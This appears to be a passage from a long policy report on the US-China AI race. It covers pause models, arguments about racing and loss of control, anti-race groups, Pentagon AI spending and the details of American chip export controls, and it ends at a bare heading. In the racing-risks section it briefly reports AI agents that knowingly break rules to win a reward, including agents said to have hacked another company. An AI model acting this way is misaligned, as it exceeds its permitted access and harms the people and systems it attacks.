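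The last two rows show that a lead makes the leader more willing to pause, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope, but makes the follower less willing. If C is 2, two evenly matched countries could agree to pause, but once one is ahead by 0.2, it pauses and the other races. If C is 5, the lead helps, because both countries pause even without trusting each other. So a lead is useful when the follower is very afraid of losing control, but harmful when the follower is only moderately afraid.

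The "pause" in this model is also less than a ban. If both countries pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence safely, so the model shows when countries would be careful but not when they would give up the technology. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. This is weak evidence about the present American government, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

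### The risks of being overtaken, war and loss of control

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argued that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate its benefits and neglect the alternatives. In October 2026 they joined Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, in presenting the case against racing to his field. Their paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argues that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of its AI.

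The simplest danger of racing is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. The argument that a country which doesn't compete is even more likely to fall behind assumes that its rival is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to try.

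Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. They find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over a rival's data centres while superintelligence is only a theory. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. War could also start in other ways. Governments might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines because they felt they had too little time to decide. Nobody can count AI systems the way inspectors count missiles, so each side might enter a crisis believing it was the stronger. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. Supporters of seeking a lead in AI would answer that deterrence has kept the peace among nuclear powers for decades. Rendall and colleagues think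 that record has made governments complacent.

Opponents of racing regard loss of control as potentially far worse than the other two dangers. They cite AI systems that already knowingly break rules to get a reward as evidence that this danger is more than speculation. Examples include the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A race would leave less time for research on such problems and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work on them together.

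Aschenbrenner replies that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China will not attack first and that Washington will care enough about safety to give up some of its advantage. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much. An American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States. A supporter of the lead strategy could still say that refusing to sell China chips lengthens the lead without making American companies go faster. This seems to be the strongest answer to all three papers, though it does not make the leader careful.

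Rendall and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. They put more hope in shared safety research. They argue that no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety findings. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

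### What the anti-race organisations want

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In FLI's polling, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a unilateral ban would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

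The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more pessimistic. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to present the halt as a common interest rather than a contest between nations. MIRI's researchers have since studied how countries could verify such an agreement.

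ControlAI lobbies legislators. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years while governments build the institutions to manage it. Under the plan, a single international laboratory would later do the most advanced research. PauseAI, which organises street protests, asks for a treaty and an international agency to enforce a pause.

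A ban on large training runs needs some control over chips, which makes the anti-race groups sound closer to Amodei than they are. Under export controls, Washington withholds chips from China while American companies buy as many as they like. Yudkowsky's plan would require American companies to stop large training runs too. A country that refused to sign would see less difference between the two policies, because a ban could hardly work unless its members kept chips away from everyone outside it.

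### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark divided the community into Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which doesn't want to race. He wrote that people in Camp A think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be their own company or country. He added that they tend to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

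Tegmark used two public statements to tell the camps apart. People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, but when he offered FLI's 2025 statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, none signed. A refusal is weak evidence of what an individual believes, though. Tegmark mentioned someone at a leading company who agreed with the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences of signing.

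Several people on LessWrong, the forum where Tegmark posted this, disliked the division. One accepted that the disagreement was important but objected to asking which side people were on, because it encourages them to defend a group instead of thinking about a particular belief. Another pointed out that people who support incompatible policies may still be unsure and open to persuasion. The reply *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called the framing counterproductive and proposed a different one. His defenders answered that if one policy would kill everybody, its opponents have to say so plainly, even if that ends some friendships.

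A large group falls between the two sides. In an informal poll on a forum for effective altruists, 13% never wanted anyone to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and another 21% wanted one if a particular event or threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The poll drew just 39 votes, and one of its readers noted that no large donors or major funders had taken part, so it is weak evidence of what the people whose money and jobs shape the field think.

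### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate on how fast to go, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

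Amodei, whose company Tegmark had accused of promoting a suicide race, now agreed that the industry was going too fast. The dispute shifted to how long to slow down and how to deal with China. Amodei wants an extra year or two of safety work, while FLI would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Amodei's slowdown depends on an American lead, which in his January essay he wanted to protect by refusing to sell China advanced chips. If that lead shrank to a few weeks, his plan would leave little time for safety work. Tegmark thinks both countries should stop for their own good, whoever is ahead.

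### Common ground with disarmament campaigners

FLI belongs to both the AI safety and disarmament movements. After organising the 2015 letter, it worked with Stuart Russell on *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students and politicians. Campaigners showed it at the UN in Geneva during talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 FLI organised a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. Tegmark still supports a treaty against them and shares the disarmament movement's view that fear of a rival is a bad reason to build something dangerous.

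Tegmark's argument about a suicide race does not apply to most autonomous weapons. An army with better armed drones than its enemy can win a war with them, so by his own definition this is an ordinary arms race. He also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of it, and he wants to go "full steam ahead" with tools that meet safety standards. When he described the two camps, he wrote that controllable AI would let countries pursue even military dominance if they wished. This position would offer little protection to campaigners who object to machines selecting human targets.

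Katzke and Futerman leave military drones to separate agreements, but their reasoning suggests that such agreements would be hard to achieve. Drawing on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, they argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when countries have not yet built it into their armies and economies. A project to build superintelligence might meet both conditions. Autonomous weapons probably meet neither, since a software update may be enough to let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets.

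The two movements also expect different things from a treaty. Every country that gives up landmines spares some people from injury, even if Russia and the United States stay out. A single country could defeat a ban on superintelligence by ignoring it, so the ban's supporters need the great powers to join from the start and a way to deal with holdouts. Tegmark imagines the United States and China "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting their standards.

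Yudkowsky goes much further, writing in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. Katzke and Futerman disagree because they think fear of the conflict that a race would cause may be enough to restrain countries. The Mine Ban Treaty deals with suspected violations through questions and fact-finding missions. Groups such as the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which seeks total disarmament, would find it hard to support a treaty enforced by bombing.

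## Whether the United States and China are in a race

The arguments for and against racing both depend on what China is doing. When people say that the United States and China are in an AI race, they may mean that companies from the two countries compete for customers, that each country is trying to build AGI before the other, or that each country's armed forces are adopting AI because the other's are. Any one of these could be true without the others. The companies clearly compete. There is little evidence that the Chinese government wants to reach AGI first. The case for calling the military contest an arms race has grown stronger in 2026, but it depends on money the Pentagon may not get.

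### The commercial contest

Analysts at CEPA, a Washington think tank, consider revenue and market share the most reliable measures of who is ahead commercially. Anyone can pick from the many other statistics to support their view, but the analysts think the data, on balance, suggest the United States is ahead.

That lead is small in model quality. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Stanford University figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that leads in AI shrink because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons through a problem before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth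 pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also train their models on the outputs of rivals' models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that competition in AI has no finish line. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. An AI that improved itself could also give its owner a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns to let others catch up. If they are right, the commercial contest is much like the one in cars, where being ahead has some value but nobody wins permanently.

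### Whether China is trying to build AGI first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made the best-known case against an AGI race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He extended the argument in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu summarised much of that paper in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

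Their main evidence is what the Chinese government has published. The government's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a single momentous invention.

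A government could publish one plan and pursue another, so what it does with its computing power is better evidence of its intentions. Lu reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing, which she regards as necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is a good reason to doubt that China has its own Manhattan Project, but it is weaker evidence about whether Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. American companies are trying to build AGI as fast as they can, even though Washington hasn't pooled the country's computing power either.

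The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Lu replies that they have far less money than American companies. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the choice of Zhipu favors Lu's argument, since Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion, four times Microsoft's investment. Alibaba won't spend all of that on AGI, because it also sells cloud computing.

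China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This goes further than the AI+ Initiative but sets no target or date. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in AI at only several months or more. The quality of Chinese models shows that Chinese companies are capable, but it is weaker evidence that their government wants a race.

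Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. Several prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical explanation for China's emphasis on adoption: Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to bet everything on ever larger models.

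Supporters of export controls could cite Ng's explanation as evidence that the controls are working. If China is holding back mainly because it lacks chips, it might start racing once it had enough. If Beijing simply sees AI as a tool for economic growth, more chips would change much less. The published evidence doesn't settle which is true.

### The contest in military AI

China's armed forces are openly seeking AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the center's researchers have examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the army wants to buy but don't establish what it has in service. The analyst Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review's *A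 Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. Even if he is right, the army can buy from other companies.

American officials talk about military AI as a contest they have to win. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes the Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power". In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. Defense One (2026) described it as "limping along" by 2025, without steady funding or a permanent home. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

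Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that this kind of rivalry is not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which countries of roughly comparable strength are in an arms race when they simultaneously increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He preferred to call the rivalry a security dilemma.

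In an interview recorded in October 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, Scharre called the contest an "adoption competition". He assumed that the best Chinese models were 6 to 12 months behind the best American ones, but thought the US military was at least five years behind both in putting AI to use. This is a serious problem for the view that a lead in models will quickly bring military superiority, because the lead is much shorter than the military's delay in adopting AI.

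Scharre also rejected a common claim in Washington that China will automate its weapons more readily because its leaders distrust their soldiers. The Chinese officers he had spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it. He worried more that China's military might skip tests because it felt behind, or because Xi Jinping had ordered it to deploy a system.

Other scholars mostly share his view of AI competition as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that they tend not to call the general competition an arms race, though some authors think it could include one in military AI. Any such race would involve more than two countries. Chatham House (2026) says that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide and that smaller powers have an opportunity to catch up.

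### Scharre's 1% figure

Scharre's strongest evidence in the interview was that AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget. "That's not an arms race," he said. "That's not even a priority." He attributed the figure to Bloomberg from "a couple years ago". His 2021 article cites a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of a budget of just over $700 billion. If he meant that estimate, the 1% was rounded up, covered only research and development, and was five years old.

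The figure no longer describes what the Pentagon wants to spend. For fiscal year 2027 it has asked for $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure data centres (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*) and a further $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and supplying forces under attack (DefenseScoop, 2026). The total defence request is $1.5 trillion.

| Spending | Amount | Share of defence total |
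|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI computing, 2027 request | $29.5 billion | 2.0% |
| Drones and autonomy, 2027 request | $53.6 billion | 3.6% |
| Both 2027 requests together | $83.1 billion | 5.5% |

AI's true share in 2027 is probably between 2% and 5.5%. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, which means much of the money would go to aircraft and boats rather than AI. The new group's 2026 budget of $225.9 million is also a misleading baseline, because the 2027 request includes drone spending from across the department.

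Scharre told his interviewer that the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter. The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed about $14 billion for the F-35 in 2027, less than half of what the Pentagon wants for AI computing.

The money may not arrive. The full request is about 44% above the 2026 level, according to National Law Review's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, but $350 billion of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures in the Senate by simple majority. Without that $350 billion, the increase falls to about 9%, just under Wallace's threshold even before adjusting for inflation. Breaking Defense (2026) found that most of the drone money also depends on reconciliation.

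Wallace's definition also requires the rival to speed up. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, which is quick but well short of 10%, although many foreign analysts think the official figure leaves a lot out. China is also not the only reason for the American increase, which would pay for missile defence and more munitions too, and much of the Pentagon's interest in drones comes from the war in Ukraine. So the two countries don't clearly meet Wallace's definition yet, but Scharre's figure is no longer good evidence of that.

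### Who promoted the idea of a race

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence companies soon began to warn of a race. According to Transformer, people who used race framing, the description of AI as a contest that either the United States or China must win, usually wanted something specific:

| Year | Who | What they wanted |
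|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy |
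| 2024 | The investors Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of a Californian AI safety bill |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws |

Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

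None of this shows that the claims were false. A company that sells software to the Pentagon has a reason to exaggerate the threat from China, but it would have just as much reason to discuss a real one. Altman's claim was doubtful because nobody has produced evidence of such a project, not because he wanted money. The critics have interests too. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, the large AI safety funder, though Lu's article criticises the influence of groups that Coefficient also funded.

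Motives are even harder to judge when someone changes position. According to the Cairo Review, Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He now runs a company that would benefit if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but he may also have decided that the race was coming anyway.

People who believe there is a race still disagree about what to do about it. Anthropic cites the race to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which has little to do with building AGI first.

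### Race framing as an argument against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it. The following year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation used the same argument in Congress. The House passed the ban, but it never became law. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, including when it asked for looser copyright rules on training data.

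Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are competing, and asks whether deregulation would make either one safer. He identifies three assumptions behind the case for deregulation: that going faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards given up for it. He rejects all three, arguing that capabilities spread within months, that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker oversight makes it easier for anyone to misuse AI, including the country's enemies.

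The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. If China is only months behind, opponents of regulation can say that even a short delay would end the United States' lead. They would still have to show that the particular rule causes a delay, and that a few months' lead outweighs the harm the rule prevents. Arbel and Tokson similarly think an American lead is worth having, but not so valuable that AI should be exempt from the cost-benefit analysis applied to medicines and cars.

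Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied the argument to weapons as well as companies. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what people want. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives an example of haste in a weapons programme. Under pressure from a funding deadline, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. Fear of a rival could create the same pressure, whether or not the rival was really close.

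### How a false belief could start a race

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how misjudging a rival can start a real race. In their example, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Suppose China would hold back, but Washington puts the chance of that at only 5%, so Washington races. Once Beijing sees this, its better option is to race too. Washington's belief then looks correct, but both countries end up much worse off than if they had held back.

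Scharre points out that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies suffered more and neither gained much. Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race could work the same way, with each country taking the other's investments as proof that the race is real. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

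One participant's complaint doesn't show that Chinese policy changed. Beijing had also set its goal for 2030 before most of the American campaigning began, so China might have competed hard whatever Americans said. Rendall and colleagues point to signs that neither government is fully committed to a race. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China.

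If China began racing towards AGI, the first sign would probably be Beijing taking chips from several companies and giving them to one national project. Beijing might also stop Chinese companies from publishing their research and releasing their models for anyone to download, or set a date for reaching AGI. But a race that China had wanted all along would look much the same. Showing that American talk had caused it would require evidence that these changes followed particular American decisions, and that Chinese officials had used those decisions to win arguments against colleagues who preferred to wait. China's new Five-Year Plan cautiously mentioned AGI eight months after the American AI Action Plan, but the mention could just as easily reflect how much AI had improved in the meantime.

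## How chip export controls work and what they have achieved

If China is holding back from a race to AGI because its companies lack chips, American export controls may be one of the causes. Export controls are government rules that ban selling certain goods abroad or require a license to do so. Since October 2022, the United States has applied these rules to the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. China has much less computing power for AI than the United States, as supporters of the controls hoped, but its best models are only months behind the best American ones.

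### Which chips are on the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether an AI chip belongs on the export control list mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Many chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so they get the same score with either length.

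The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists the thresholds. The strictest category covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could avoid the controls by selling several small chips in place of one large one. A second category covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

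Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the fastest version of the H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. BIS doesn't allow this shortcut, so it counts 989.5 trillion operations, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The H200 has the same processing speed, according to Nvidia's specifications, but more and faster memory. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion operations per second.

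| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 4.8 |

The H100 and H200 score more than three times the main threshold. The H20 scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold.

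The score ignores memory, which turned out to be a serious gap. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 is poor for training large models but good for running them. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, to the list as a separate item.

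### Who needs a licence

A company that wants to send a listed chip to China has to apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS consults other government departments. BIS reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", so the applicant has to give it a reason to approve them. The same policy applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. Sellers also need licences for several dozen other countries that the US government regards as security risks.

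The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, so the list would be easy to avoid if it covered only goods leaving American ports. The foreign direct product rule therefore puts a foreign-made chip under American law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does. BIS extended this approach to some foreign chip-making machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

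The United States needed help from its allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own export restrictions in 2023.

A chip factory may not know who its real customer is. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei's AI chips, on orders placed through other companies. BIS now presumes that an advanced chip leaving a factory is a controlled AI chip. The factory can overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved designer vouches for the chip's score or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

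BIS also investigates violations, and the Justice Department prosecutes them. In December 2025 prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for Nvidia.

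### From the 2022 rule to the H200

BIS revised its October 2022 rule a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and gave its reasons for the original rule there. It wanted to limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. It wrote that China wanted to train AI models on advanced chips and use them to overtake "the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". To companies that complained it had consulted them too little before acting, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

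The first version of the controls covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power but had slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which blocked both chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new thresholds.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

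The Trump administration changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within months. In April 2025 it said Nvidia needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because buyers there might put it in supercomputers. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

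On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. BIS put this into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. The US government was now willing to let China buy a chip with faster memory than the H100 and the same processing power, though it had blocked sales of the H100 itself since 2022. The H200 also has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which had needed a special decision months earlier.

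Under the policy, Nvidia's shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and they may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This argument is as much commercial as military. Supporters hope that Chinese companies that build on Nvidia's chips will be slower to switch to Huawei's.

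For months, hardly any H200s reached China. Kessler testified in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were negligible even though more companies had American licences. Beijing had become the main obstacle. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China had let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

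The word "minimal" was soon out of date, because Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Even so, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

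### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 758 H200s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

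The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on to China. It exempts qualifying American companies operating in those countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that sales to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, unless only preapproved organisations take part. The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

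The BIS press release on the remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its authority, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it that authority. If Congress doesn't enact the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS is accepting public comments on its rule until 19 January.

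At the end of 2026, an American company can still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia isn't shipping them and Beijing doesn't want many. Renting chips has become harder. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures without naming any.

### The AI safety community's part in the controls

People from the AI safety community recommended controls on chips well before 2022. Software and research ideas spread too easily to control, but a government can track the few companies that make advanced chips.

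Much of this work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank started with funding from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In 2020 he urged Congress to work with allies on controls for chip-making equipment. In February of that year, Carrick Flynn, who had also worked at the Oxford institute, argued in a CSET paper that controls on general-purpose AI software were unlikely to work and that chip-making equipment was a better target. Saif Khan, who wrote several of CSET's studies of the chip industry, joined the National Security Council staff in 2021. Matheny worked on technology and national security in the White House in 2021 and 2022, then became head of the RAND Corporation.

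People with ties to the community developed the case for the controls, and some of them held relevant government jobs when officials were writing the rule or shortly before. This does not show that the government acted for their reasons. The first Trump administration had already used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, and BIS cited weapons and surveillance, not loss of control of AI, to justify the 2022 rule.

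Effective altruists debated on their forum whether the controls were hawkish, after the US-China commission called in November 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Critics saw the controls as a central example of hawkishness and a natural step towards the commission's proposal, because the aim was to beat China. Defenders replied that CSET had done a lot to debunk exaggerated claims about Chinese AI, which it feared would feed an arms race. They also thought it mattered that the controls set China back without directly speeding up American work. One participant suggested that people who work in Washington become tougher on China because they lose influence there if they take a softer position.

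The defenders have a point about speed, but it answers only part of the criticism. Export controls can look hostile to the Chinese government even if they don't change the pace of American AI, which matters to anyone who also hopes for an agreement with China.

### Three reasons to support the controls

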